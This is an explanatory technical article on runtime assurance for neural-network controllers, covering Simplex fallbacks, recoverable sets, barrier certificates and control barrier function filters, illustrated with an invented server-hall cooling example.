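# Runtime assurance for learned controllers: verified fallbacks, safety filters and what they depend on

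## What a safety envelope around a learned controller is

Runtime assurance is a way of running a controller that nobody has proved safe. Engineers leave the controller in charge of a machine or process and put a few small, checkable parts around it: a monitor that tracks the machine's condition, a simpler fallback controller, and a rule for overriding any command that would break a safety limit. Those parts, with the limits they enforce, make up a safety envelope. The method dates from the 1990s, but it matters more now because many of the controllers engineers want to use are neural networks, like the one Google has used to set the cooling in its data centers.

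### The control loop

A controller works in a loop with a physical system, such as a cooling system, an aircraft or a power grid, which control engineers call the plant. Sensors measure the plant, the controller computes a command from the measurements, actuators (valves, fans, motors) carry out the command, and the sensors measure again. The plant's state is the set of numbers needed to predict what it will do next under a given series of commands. For a car on a straight road, these are position and speed. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the field, uses a separate term, the disturbance, for whatever the prediction misses, such as wind, a worn motor or a modeling error.

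In an invented example, a server hall must stay at or below 32 °C. The servers heat it, and a learned controller sets the cooling $u$ anywhere between 0 (off) and 1 (full). The temperature changes by $1.0 - 1.5u$ °C per minute, so the hall warms by 1.0 °C a minute with no cooling, cools by 0.5 °C a minute with full cooling, and holds steady at $u = 2/3$. A monitor reads the temperature once a minute. If the envelope takes over, it switches to full fallback cooling, which takes 3 minutes to start, and the hall gets no cooling until then. Real halls are more complicated, but the delay alone is enough to cause most of the difficulties that real envelopes have.

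### Why engineers do not just verify the network

A neural network is a long chain of weighted sums, each passed through a simple nonlinear function, with weights set by training rather than by an engineer. Verifying a network means proving that its output meets a stated condition for every input in some region. There are too many inputs to test one by one. In the most common design, each unit leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each unit whose input could be positive or negative over the region therefore splits the problem into two cases, and fifty such units give up to $2^{50}$ cases, about a thousand trillion. Verification tools avoid most of that work by computing bounds that hold for all the cases at once, then splitting the problem only where the bounds are too loose to settle the question.

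Tools for verifying neural networks have improved a lot but still fall short. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on a contest that eleven teams entered, and write that the problem "remains an open problem". They also had to tighten the rules for counterexamples. Many proofs apply to exact arithmetic, while real networks run in rounded arithmetic. Under the old tolerances, one tool could prove a property that another refuted, and the judges could in principle have had to accept both results.

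All of that concerns a network on its own. A controller's commands change the plant, and the changed plant supplies the next input, so a safety proof has to follow the network and plant together over many steps, and the bounds get looser along the way. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, tested a new tool for this problem on 12 standard benchmark instances, the largest of which have 12 state variables. The safety claim holds in eight of them, and the tool certified six of those eight. None of the six tools in the comparison could certify the other two, a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft. The docking problem has only four state variables, so size alone doesn't explain the difficulty. But the tools are improving quickly. On one vehicle benchmark, the new tool took 79 seconds, while an older one took about four and a half hours.

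Small networks controlling small plants can sometimes be verified, so "cannot be verified" is too strong as a general claim. Two problems would remain even with faster tools. First, someone has to write down the property to prove. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) lists specification alongside scalability as a severe difficulty for large learned components. Second, a proof covers only one set of weights, so a retrained network needs a new one. An envelope that doesn't rely on the network's internals needs no new proof after retraining, and the tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) counts this among the method's main advantages. The tutorial adds that an envelope should increase confidence in a system but should not replace all confidence in the main controller.

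### Safe states that are already beyond recovery

The safe set is the set of plant states that break no safety limit. In the server hall, it is every temperature up to 32 °C. An envelope that intervened only at the edge of the safe set would act too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so its state is still in the safe set, but to stop in time it would have to brake at roughly 167 times the force of gravity.

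Their simplified model gives the exact boundary. Let the strongest braking be one unit of deceleration, $d$ the distance to the wall and $v$ the speed toward it. The car needs a distance of $v^2/2$ to stop, so it can avoid the wall only if

$$v^2 \le 2d.$$

At distance 8, a car moving at speed 4 can just stop in time. At speed 5 it needs 12.5 units to stop, so it will crash, even though its state stays inside the safe set until the impact.

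The recoverable set is the part of the safe set from which the fallback controller can keep the plant safe from then on. In the server hall, calling the fallback leaves the hall without cooling for three minutes, so the temperature rises by 3.0 °C before it falls. The temperature peaks at exactly 32.0 °C if the fallback is called at 29.0 °C, and at 33.0 °C if it is called at 30.0 °C. A hall at 30.0 °C is therefore in the safe set but outside the recoverable set.

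Unlike the car, the hall at 30.0 °C can still stay safe, because the temperature never rises if the learned controller happens to keep the cooling at two thirds or more. But safety then depends entirely on the learned controller, which nobody has verified. The recoverable set depends on both the plant and the fallback, so a fallback that started in one minute would extend it to 31.0 °C. Once the start-up has begun, the state must also include the time left, because a hall at 31.0 °C will be fine with one minute to go but not with three.

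The literature uses these names in confusing ways. Hobbs and colleagues and Hsu and colleagues both use "safe set" for the states from which a controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. They use "constraint set" for the larger set of states that break no limit.

### What the envelope does to a command

At each step, the envelope receives the plant's state and the learned controller's proposed command, then sends a command to the actuators. If the proposed command is acceptable, the envelope passes it on unchanged. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) sorts existing methods by what the envelope does when the proposed command is unacceptable. The server hall can illustrate all of these methods.

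Suppose the hall is at 28.6 °C and the learned controller proposes $u = 0.2$. By the next reading the temperature would be 29.3 °C, outside the recoverable set. In one kind of envelope, a decision module rejects the proposal and hands control to the fallback, and the hall peaks at 31.6 °C. Another kind changes the command as little as possible. Here the smallest sufficient cooling is $u = 0.4$, which brings the hall to exactly 29.0 °C, and the learned controller keeps control. A third kind restricts the choice beforehand, so the learned controller can only pick a value between 0.4 and 1. Krasowski and colleagues call these three methods action replacement, action projection and action masking, respectively.

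Each method has a drawback. Switching can be abrupt, as with a car Hobbs and colleagues mention, whose only intervention is to brake as hard as it can. Altering requires a measure of how far one command is from another, which may not exist for choices such as opening a valve or starting a pump. Restricting requires the whole set of acceptable commands at every step. Krasowski and colleagues note that when there is no time to compute that set, a failsafe controller is the only feasible source of a replacement command. Engineers use the term safety filter for any component that passes safe commands and replaces or alters unsafe ones. They often compute the altered command with a control barrier function, which limits how fast the state may approach the edge of a chosen set.

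The guarantee behind all of these is proved by induction. The plant starts in a state with at least one acceptable command. A command is acceptable only if every state it can lead to is safe and also has an acceptable command. As long as the plant receives only acceptable commands, every later state is therefore safe and has an acceptable command. In the hall, at a reading of 29.0 °C, every cooling level from two thirds upward is acceptable, and any of them keeps the next reading at or below 29.0 °C.

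However, "every state it can lead to" refers to states in a model. Krasowski and colleagues require the model to be conformant, meaning that it covers everything relevant that the real plant can do, including the effects of whatever its designers are unsure about. If new servers heat the hall by 1.2 °C a minute instead of the modelled 1.0 °C, a fallback called at 29.0 °C peaks at 32.6 °C, even though the induction is still valid for the model.

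A cautious check will also reject some harmless commands, and the goal of safety alone doesn't limit how cautious the check can be. Hsu and colleagues point out that a robot that never moves will never cause a collision in a static room, but some customers would not be satisfied with it.

### From software upgrades to learned controllers

The Simplex architecture, the best-known switching design, began as an answer to an expensive industrial problem. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe a factory whose researchers had demonstrated a better process on a pilot plant. The factory never adopted it because the technician who wrote the control code had left, the last attempt to change that code had stopped production, and the line manager did not want another attempt.

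Backup computers did not help with this. Engineers usually ran identical software on several machines and followed the majority. Sha and colleagues saw that upgrading a minority of the machines then has no effect, because the others outvote them, while upgrading a majority lets a bug in the new code bring down the whole system. Under the Simplex proposal, the system judges the new controller by what happens to the plant instead of comparing outputs. The old and new controllers may issue quite different commands, provided that both keep the plant within the same stated requirements. A trusted safety unit sits between the new software and the outside, so that it can hold the process in a safe condition if the new software misbehaves.

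Sha and colleagues demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps balancing it. They invited audience members to rewrite the control software while it ran and add any bugs they liked. They reported that these changes could improve the balancing but never degrade it. They gave no counts of trials or failures, so this is evidence that the idea worked on one small system. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied the approach to an industrial process, plasma-enhanced chemical vapor deposition, which is a standard step in making semiconductors.

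Lui Sha generalized the idea in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation from Sha's department, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other. For example, a program can run a fast, intricate sorting routine, check the result, and fall back on a slow, formally verified one if the check fails. This is harder when controlling a plant, because a minute of bad cooling can't be undone. The check has to happen while the fallback can still succeed, which is why the recoverable set matters so much.

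The monitor tracks only the plant's state and the proposed command, so this design does not depend on why the main controller is untrustworthy. It handles a buggy upgrade, a tired human operator and a neural network in the same way. Retraining a network is also an upgrade in the 1995 sense, because it puts new control code of uncertain quality into a running plant. In their 2026 research agenda, Zheng and colleagues still put a Simplex design at the bottom of their proposed system, with a learned controller in the role of the new software and a verified controller as the fallback.

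### What different kinds of evidence can show

A proof about an envelope covers every case that fits its assumptions, including cases nobody thought to try, but gives no protection in other cases. Hsu and colleagues write that such guarantees state the conditions under which a particular kind of failure will not occur, and complain that critics take them for promises of absolute safety. For the server hall, the conditions include the heating rate, an accurate thermometer, a fallback that starts within 3 minutes, and a computer that runs the override rule on time.

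Tests can expose a wrong assumption because they involve the real sensor or compressor, but they cover only the cases the testers tried. Software can behave well on one input and badly on a nearly identical one, so it is risky to assume that it will handle untested inputs as it handled similar tested ones. Statistical methods do better by drawing cases at random and bounding the error rate, but the bound holds for a plant only if its future cases come from the same distribution.

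An operating record shows what happened under real conditions, often over a long time, but usually not long enough to establish that failures are very rare. If failures occur independently and at a constant rate, a year (8,760 hours) without one supports, at 95% confidence, a failure rate no higher than about one in 2,900 hours. Hobbs and colleagues cite a threshold in commercial aviation of about one in a billion flight hours. If the monitor never calls for the fallback during that year, the record also provides no evidence that the fallback starts in three minutes.

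## Proofs about switching to a verified fallback

The proof that a Simplex switch is safe is short, and most of the work is in making its premises true. It uses the same induction as every safety envelope, applied to recoverable states. The decision module uses the plant model to compute every state the plant could reach under the proposed command before the next decision. If all those states are recoverable, the learned controller may act. Otherwise the fallback takes over, and it still has time to do so because the current state is recoverable. Either way, the plant is in a recoverable state at the next decision.

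Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, reduce the requirement to two conditions on a set of states $R$, with the fallback in charge:

$$R \cap \mathrm{Bad} = \emptyset, \qquad \mathrm{Reach}_\infty(R) \subseteq R.$$

In words, no state in $R$ breaks a limit, and a plant that starts in $R$ never leaves it. $R$ doesn't have to contain every recoverable state. A smaller set gives the same guarantee but causes some unnecessary interventions. Engineers rarely know the exact recoverable set of a complicated plant, so they use whatever part of it they can certify.

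The learned controller appears in neither condition, so the premises all concern the rest of the system:

- The plant starts in a recoverable state.
- The model covers what the real plant can do.
- Disturbances stay within a known bound. If the heat load could jump by any amount, no temperature would be recoverable.
- The timing holds. The check has to finish before the command is due, and the fallback has to start as quickly as the proof assumes.
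- The decision module has the correct state. Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, assume that the controllers see the full state, and warn that reconstructing it from past measurements is error-prone.

### The threshold in the server hall

In the server hall, the fallback can hold the temperature at or below 32 °C if the monitor switches to it at 29.0 °C or lower. A monitor that waited for a reading of 29.0 °C could switch too late, because it reads the temperature only once a minute. The hall could be at 28.9 °C at one reading, get no cooling for a minute, and be at 29.9 °C at the next. It would then warm to 32.9 °C during the fallback's three-minute start-up.

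A rule that uses only the temperature therefore has to allow for four minutes without cooling, one before the next reading and three during start-up:

$$32 - 1.0 \times (1 + 3) = 28\ ^\circ\mathrm{C}.$$

At a reading of 28.0 °C or below, the learned controller can do anything at all for the next minute. Above that, the fallback takes over. For a limit $L$, a fastest heating rate $r$, a monitoring interval $m$ and a start-up time $s$, the threshold is $L - r(m+s)$. Slower equipment lowers it quickly:

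| Time between readings | Fallback start-up | Fastest heating | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 min | 1 min | 1.0 °C/min | 30.0 °C |
| 1 min | 3 min | 1.0 °C/min | 28.0 °C |
| 1 min | 3 min | 1.2 °C/min | 27.2 °C |
| 5 min | 3 min | 1.0 °C/min | 24.0 °C |
| 1 min | 10 min | 1.0 °C/min | 21.0 °C |

The 28 °C rule assumes that the learned controller might turn the cooling off completely. A decision module that also checks the proposed cooling level $u$ can be more generous. It needs only the next reading to be recoverable, so it accepts a command at temperature $T$ whenever

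$$T + 1.0 - 1.5u \le 29.0.$$

It again gives a minimum of $u = 0.4$ at 28.6 °C, where the temperature-only rule would already have switched, at 28 °C. The command-based rule is more permissive, but it depends on the actuators carrying out the command. If a valve jams shut, the hall warms by 1.0 °C a minute whatever the learned controller proposes. The temperature-only rule still works in that case, as long as the fallback doesn't use the same valve, but the command-based rule may not.

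Phan and colleagues describe the general version of the temperature-only rule. The engineer shrinks the recoverable set by the maximum distance the state can move in one time step, and the decision module switches as soon as the plant is outside the smaller set. As alternatives, they list simulating one step, if the model is deterministic, or computing all the states reachable in one step.

### Finding the recoverable states

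Finding a suitable set $R$ is easy for the hall because a single number approximately describes its state and its worst heating rate is constant. Most plants require other methods, and the literature describes three main ones.

The oldest method uses a Lyapunov function, a formula $V$ that is something like an energy. It is zero at the plant's target state and falls everywhere else while the fallback is in charge. Because $V$ never rises, a plant that starts with $V \le c$ keeps $V \le c$ forever. The engineer looks for the largest $c$ such that every state with $V \le c$ is within the limits. Those states satisfy both conditions for $R$, and at runtime the decision module only has to check whether $V \le c$.

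Suppose a robot must stay within 1 m of its path, and its fallback steers so that the sideways offset $y$ obeys $\ddot y = -y - \dot y$, in metres and seconds. With $v = \dot y$ for the sideways speed, one Lyapunov function is

$$V = 1.5y^2 + yv + v^2, \qquad \dot V = -(y^2 + v^2).$$

The largest level set that fits inside the limit is $V \le 1.25$. For a robot exactly on its path, this certifies sideways speeds up to 1.12 m/s. Solving the equation of motion shows that the fallback can recover from speeds up to 1.83 m/s. The certificate excludes many recoverable states because the level set is an ellipse whose proportions come from $V$, while the true recoverable set has a different shape.

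*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual trade-off with fixed ellipses, which take little computation to check but are conservative for nonlinear plants. Linear plants are the best case. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) write in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that when the plant and its limits are linear, engineers can get the fallback and the switching rule together by solving a linear matrix inequality, a standard type of optimization problem. They know of no comparably direct method for nonlinear plants.

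A reachability analysis tool starts from a set of states, computes a new set that covers every state the plant could reach next, and repeats. Before deployment, engineers run it with the fallback as the controller until the new sets fall entirely inside the ones already computed. If none of those sets contains a bad state, their union can serve as $R$. During operation, the decision module can run the same kind of computation for one control period to check where a proposed command might lead.

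The computed sets are usually larger than the true reachable sets. For plants that combine continuous motion with sudden changes of mode, exact reachability is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. Tools therefore compute sets that are guaranteed to contain the true ones. This overestimate is safe, but it accumulates, and after enough steps the sets may be so large that they never fall back inside the earlier ones. The proof then fails even though the fallback is safe. In the online version, a check that takes longer than the control period is useless unless the system does something safe in the meantime.

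### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is more flexible than a Lyapunov function because it doesn't need to fall toward a target. It is a function $h$ of the state that is negative in every state that breaks a limit and that satisfies, while the fallback is in charge,

$$\dot h + \sigma(h) \ge 0,$$

where $\sigma$ is an increasing function with $\sigma(0)=0$. If $h$ ever gets down to zero, the inequality forces $\dot h \ge 0$, so $h$ can't become negative. Every state with $h > 0$ is therefore recoverable.

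For the hall, let $\tau$ be the number of minutes of start-up left, which is 3 when the fallback is off. Then $h = 32 - T - 1.0\tau$ works. During start-up the temperature rises by 1.0 °C a minute while $\tau$ falls by one, so $h$ stays constant. Once the cooling is running, $h$ rises by 0.5 a minute.

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, turn such a certificate into a switching rule automatically. Their design, barrier-based Simplex, uses a Taylor expansion to predict the value of $h$ at the end of the next control period, of length $\eta$, if the proposed command $u$ goes through:

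$$\hat h(x,u) = h + \dot h\,\eta + \frac{\ddot h}{2}\eta^2 + \dots$$

The expansion stops after a chosen number of terms, and $\lambda(u)$ is an upper bound on the error from dropping the rest. The fallback takes over if $\hat h(x,u) - \lambda(u) \le 0$. It also takes over if any variable could leave its permitted range within one period, because the error bound holds only inside those ranges. In the hall, a single derivative gives the exact answer, $\hat h = 29 - T - (1.0 - 1.5u)$, and the rule is the same as the earlier command-based rule, except that it also switches when $\hat h$ is exactly zero.

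This approach is fast because the computationally heavy optimization happens beforehand and the decision module evaluates polynomials, which had between 41 and 92 terms in a model of a small power grid. To find the certificate, Damare and colleagues start with the best level set of a Lyapunov function and use an optimizer to expand it into a larger region. They also implemented a method that trains a neural network to act as the certificate. A solver checks the network against the defining conditions and, if the check fails, returns a counterexample for further training. The search for a certificate does not have to be reliable, provided that the final check is sound.

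The published proof of the switching rule has a gap. Damare and colleagues treat $\hat h - \lambda$ as a lower bound on the value throughout the control period, but $\hat h$ predicts only the value at the end. The value could become negative during the period and recover before the end, as $(t-0.5)^2 - 0.1$ does between $t=0$ and $t=1$. The part of the rule about permitted ranges covers any limit that is a range for one variable, so the gap matters only for more complicated limits. With the 3.2-millisecond control period in their grid model, a harmful dip would have to be extremely short. The gap is also easy to fix by using the lowest predicted value over the period instead of the last one. Maderbacher and colleagues avoid the problem by modeling every violation as a state that the model can't leave, so a violation in the middle of a period is still visible at the end.

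For the grid model, the neural network ran on a computer off campus, and the 4.34-millisecond round trip made each command arrive one control period late. A late command from the learned controller reduces performance but doesn't compromise safety, as long as the decision module checks it against the current state rather than the state the network received. The proof would no longer hold if the check or the fallback were late.

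### Checking a backup plan instead of the fallback

All of these methods require a proof about the fallback before the plant starts. In the Black-Box Simplex architecture of Mehmood and colleagues, neither the learned controller nor the fallback needs any verification. The decision module stores a backup plan, a sequence of commands that it has already checked. At each step the learned controller proposes a command, and the fallback proposes a new plan that begins with this command. If the new plan passes the check, the decision module stores it and carries out its first command, which is the one the learned controller proposed. If the new plan fails, the decision module discards it and carries out the next command of the stored plan.

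A plan passes the check only if it is permanently safe, meaning that under every allowed disturbance the plant stays within its limits throughout the sequence and forever afterwards while the last command repeats. In the hall, suppose the temperature is 28.0 °C and the learned controller proposes no cooling. The fallback generates the plan "no cooling for a minute, then start full cooling and leave it on". The temperature would peak at 32.0 °C, so the plan passes. At 28.5 °C the same plan would peak at 32.5 °C, so it fails. The system then continues with the plan from the previous reading, whose next command is to start full cooling, and the temperature peaks at 31.5 °C. If a bug made the fallback generate a plan that never started the cooling, the check would reject that too.

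Mehmood and colleagues prove that the plant stays safe whatever the two controllers do, if the decision module starts with a permanently safe plan and its check accepts only permanently safe plans. The proof is the Simplex induction, with "the decision module holds a safe plan" in place of "the fallback can recover". This theorem also covers a check that rejects every plan, so they add a second one about unnecessary interventions. The learned controller keeps control throughout if its commands are always recoverable, the fallback finds a permanently safe plan whenever one exists, and the check accepts every such plan. Real fallbacks and checks won't meet these conditions, so the second theorem describes an ideal to aim for.

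This approach requires more computation during operation. With a deterministic model, the decision module can check a plan by simulating it once. With disturbances, it needs reachability analysis, and the reachable sets widen over time because a stored list of commands doesn't react to what happens along the way. The check took only about 2 milliseconds in an example with seven simulated robots, but those robots had simple linear dynamics. If a check takes too long, the decision module abandons it and continues with the stored plan, so slow computation causes interventions rather than accidents. This is an advantage over designs that need an answer within every control period.

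A plan must also end in a way that will remain safe indefinitely, and the difficulty of this depends on the system being controlled. A car can pull over and stop, and a drone can land. Fixed-wing aircraft have to keep flying, so Mehmood and colleagues suggest circles that don't intersect. Their robots' plans end with zero acceleration and paths that will never cross. In *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers*, a shorter account of the same design, Mehmood, Bak and colleagues concede that verifying command sequences quickly "is not an easy problem".

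### Extending the recoverable set

Maderbacher and colleagues keep the verified fallback but let the verified region grow while the plant runs. In their example, a number $x$ must stay between −3 and 8, and it rises by 2 or falls by 1 in each control period. The initial analysis, done before the run, verifies the fallback only for $x$ between −1 and 2. The learned controller's objective is to keep $x$ as high as possible, so it soon proposes a move from 2 to 4. The system then runs a new reachability analysis from 4 instead of immediately switching to the fallback. The analysis shows that the fallback would bring $x$ safely back into the verified region, so the system adds the new states to that region.

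The next proposal is to go to 6, where the analysis finds a real defect in the fallback. The fallback has no instruction for reversing at 6, so $x$ would keep rising past 8. The system searches for a patch, a short list of commands that leads back into the verified region. It finds "down, down", verifies it, and adds it to the fallback. One more repair extends the region to the limit of 8. The verified region never shrinks, and each addition has its own proof, so the original guarantee still holds after every change.

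This limits verification to states that the learned controller tries to visit. If the computer is too slow to do the analysis immediately, the fallback takes over as usual and the proof can run later. Running later is the realistic option for repairs, since repairing a simulated racing car's fallback over ten laps took 4 hours on one track and 18 hours on another. Maderbacher and colleagues recommend doing this in a simulator before deployment.

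Their design also handles deadlines, which most Simplex proofs leave out. In a water-tank example, whenever the level in one tank falls to 0.12 m, it must return to 0.3 m within 30 time units. This rule depends on time as well as water level, so the model includes a clock and treats a missed deadline as a bad state. The fallback takes over at the last moment when it can still meet the deadline.

Jäger and colleagues enlarge the recoverable set differently, by certifying several fallbacks for the same robot. The robot must stay within 1 m of its path, and how well a fallback recovers depends on how sharply the path bends. A recoverable region that holds for every possible bend is much smaller than one for the bend ahead. They therefore divide the possible curvatures into bins and compute a region for each bin in advance, which took about 100 minutes for one fallback on a laptop. During operation,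 the decision module estimates which curvatures the robot could meet during a recovery and uses only the states that are in the regions of all those bins.

A proposed command goes through if at least one fallback could recover from the state it leads to. The decision module records that fallback, which takes over if a later command would lead to a state from which no fallback could recover. During the recovery, control can pass to another fallback only if it has a shorter certified recovery time, so the fallbacks can't keep handing control back and forth. In the pair Jäger and colleagues chose, one fallback drives at 1.0 m/s and recovers from more states, while the other drives at 1.5 m/s and recovers faster on average.

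### Giving control back

In the traditional Simplex design, as Phan and colleagues describe it, the fallback never hands control back on its own after a switch. This is easy to prove safe, but a single bad command takes the learned controller out of use until somebody intervenes. If the fallback instead hands control back as soon as the learned controller's proposed command passes the check, the two controllers may alternate rapidly.

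The usual remedy is hysteresis, a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away. Suppose the hall's learned controller has failed and always proposes no cooling. If the fallback returns control at 28.0 °C, the next reading is 29.0 °C and the fallback starts again. The temperature climbs to 32.0 °C, then takes eight minutes to return to 28.0 °C. This cycle repeats every 12 minutes, or every 18 minutes if the fallback returns control at 26.0 °C. The peak is 32.0 °C in both cases, so hysteresis makes the excursions less frequent but no smaller.

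A dwell time is a minimum period that must pass between switches. The idea comes from the theory of switched systems, where alternating between two stable controllers can produce instability unless each runs long enough for the plant to settle. Instead of using a fixed dwell time, Jäger and colleagues return control to the learned controller once the Lyapunov function $V$ of the active fallback has fallen below a set fraction of its certified level. They argue that switching inside this region can't cause instability because one Lyapunov function covers all the modes. Their argument holds for the certified fallback as the path's curvature changes, but nothing makes $V$ fall under an unverified learned controller, so safety after handover depends on the ordinary check.

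The Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues has two rules for returning control to the learned controller. One simulates the learned controller for a number of steps and returns control if the check would not fail in that time. The other returns control once the plant is far enough from the switching boundary. Barrier-based Simplex uses a similar rule of thumb, returning control when $h$ is large compared with its current rate of change, so that $h$ will probably stay positive for several periods.

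Both groups write that the choice of this rule doesn't affect safety. That is true only if the first command after the handover is also recoverable. Phan and colleagues state this condition explicitly, but in the decision logic that Damare and colleagues print, the handover step tests only the rule of thumb, and the normal check resumes one period later. The algorithm of Jäger and colleagues also passes the first command unchecked, although the robot is well inside its certified region by then. In the hall, a careless rule could do harm. The hall is safe at 30.0 °C with full cooling already running, but if the fallback hands over and shuts down then, restarting it takes three minutes, and the temperature peaks at 33.0 °C even if the restart begins immediately. The simple fix is to apply the normal check to the first command too, using the state as it will be with the fallback off.

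Returning control makes more sense if the learned controller has improved in the meantime. In the Neural Simplex Architecture, the network runs in shadow mode while the fallback is in charge, so it keeps proposing commands but they never reach the plant. The system simulates the effect of each proposal, and a training algorithm penalizes the unrecoverable ones. Phan and colleagues worry that training the network on the fallback's commands instead would teach it to imitate the fallback and lose performance. Damare and colleagues tried a version that learns from the fallback's commands and their results, scored with the same kind of reward. It worked about as well as shadow mode and needed no simulation.

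### Whether verifying the fallback only moves the problem

A skeptic could object that switching to a fallback only replaces a controller that nobody can verify with one that somebody still has to verify. Maderbacher and colleagues similarly complain that in their own field, the original Simplex papers and many recent ones assume a verified fallback and a correct switching rule, and that the guarantee is lost if nobody does the verification.

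A fallback is easier to verify partly because it can be much worse at the job than the controller it replaces. Phan and colleagues give the example of a ground rover whose fallback just brakes as hard as it can. As with the car heading for a wall, one line of algebra about the stopping distance covers every state. Proving that a neural network can steer the same rover through a field of obstacles is far harder. Being able to hand control back also helps, because the fallback then doesn't have to finish the mission.

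This answer is weaker for plants that can't just stop. In the small power grid, the fallback has to keep the voltage within 3% of its target indefinitely. Damare and colleagues used a standard industrial controller but still had to rewrite its equations as polynomials to use their main method. They also left out runs in which the battery changed between charging and discharging. The difficulty comes from the plant, so a simpler fallback wouldn't remove it.

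Black-Box Simplex goes further by replacing a proof about every state with a check of one plan from one state. The check is a much smaller problem, and it lets Mehmood and colleagues use collision-avoidance networks as the fallback for simulated aircraft, though nobody has proved those networks safe. The objection then applies to the check, which has to be correct and fast enough to be useful. But the check is an ordinary computation on a known model, and engineers have much better tools for that than for verifying a trained network in a loop. On the whole, these designs do replace one problem with another, but the new problem is easier in most of the examples.

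None of them reduces the dependence on the plant model, which Jäger and colleagues tested. When the simulated robot obeyed exactly the equations used in the proof, looking one control period ahead kept it within 1 m of its path. On the physical robot the same check failed, and only looking 15 periods ahead kept every configuration within the limit on the circular test tracks. Their decision module predicts a single next state without allowing for disturbances, and the equations omit wheel slip and motor delays. They tuned the longer horizon by experiment, so the proof does not establish that safety margin. They propose adding wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits to the offline analysis so that they can derive the margin instead. Zheng and colleagues' agenda combines proof and testing from the start, with verification supplying the safety constraints and testing supplying the calibrated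 thresholds. A switching rule built that way is only as reliable as the tests behind its thresholds, even if the fallback has a complete proof.

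## Proofs about filters that alter the command

A filter that alters commands can correct the learned controller's output without switching to the fallback. Engineers usually calculate the correction with a control barrier function. It resembles the barrier certificates used for switching, which describe the plant under the fallback controller, but it treats the command as a free variable.

### The barrier condition

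The standard theory covers plants whose rate of change is a straight-line function of the command:

$$\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u.$$

Here $f(x)$ is how the state would change if the command were zero, and $g(x)$ is the extra change per unit of command. In the server hall, $f = 1.0$ and $g = -1.5$. The engineer chooses a function $h$ that is zero or positive in the states the plant may occupy and negative everywhere else. It is a control barrier function if, in each of those permitted states, the actuators can carry out some command $u$ for which

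$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$.

The condition limits how fast $h$ may fall. The limit tightens as $h$ shrinks, and at the edge of the set $h$ may not fall at all. If $\alpha(h) = ah$, the fastest permitted fall is $h(t) = h(0)e^{-at}$, which approaches zero without reaching it. If the plant satisfies the condition, $h$ stays on or above that curve, so it never becomes negative.

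*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a plant stays inside a set exactly when $\dot h \ge 0$ all along the edge. A filter that acted only at the edge would make the command jump there. Some later methods therefore required $\dot h \ge 0$ everywhere, but in the server hall this would forbid any rise in temperature and so require at least two-thirds cooling even at 20 °C. Ames, Xu and colleagues first presented a less restrictive condition at a conference in 2014 and developed it in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016). It allows $h$ to fall inside the set, but more slowly as the edge gets closer.

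The condition also moves the plant back toward the set if something pushes it out. Outside the set, $h$ is negative and $-\alpha(h)$ is positive, so $h$ has to rise.

The theorem assumes that the function $h$ is smooth and that its gradient does not vanish at the edge of the set. In their 2019 overview, Ames and colleagues note that an earlier statement of the theorem left out the gradient assumption, although the proof relied on it. The theorem also assumes that the filtered command is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change in the state changes the command by at most a proportionate amount. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which this holds for commands that a filter calculates by optimization.

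### The nearest permitted command

Many commands may satisfy the condition. The filter picks the one nearest to the learned controller's proposal $u_L$ by solving

$$u^* = \arg\min_{u \in U} \|u - u_L\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $U$ is the set of commands the actuators can carry out. This is a quadratic program: it minimizes a squared distance under constraints that are linear in $u$. Computers solve small quadratic programs in well under a millisecond.

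Suppose for now that the server hall's cooling responds immediately. With $h = 32 - T$ and $\alpha(h) = 0.25h$, the condition becomes

$$1.5u \ge 1.0 - 0.25(32 - T).$$

At 30 °C the right-hand side is 0.5, so the cooling must be at least one third. The filter raises a proposal of $u = 0.1$ to one third and leaves a proposal of 0.5 unchanged. At 28 °C or below, the constraint never binds.

| Temperature | Least cooling permitted | Command sent if the proposal is 0.1 |
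|---|---|---|
| 28 °C | 0 | 0.10 |
| 29 °C | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 30 °C | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 31 °C | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 32 °C | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 34 °C | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the learned controller fails and always proposes no cooling, a hall that starts at 28 °C warms to 30.5 °C after four minutes and 31.8 °C after twelve, but never reaches 32 °C.

The engineer's choice of $\alpha$ sets how early the filter acts. With $\alpha(h) = 0.1h$ it can start to intervene at 22 °C, and with $\alpha(h) = h$ only at 31 °C. Both choices give the same guarantee for the model. Intervening later leaves the learned controller more freedom but requires sharper corrections.

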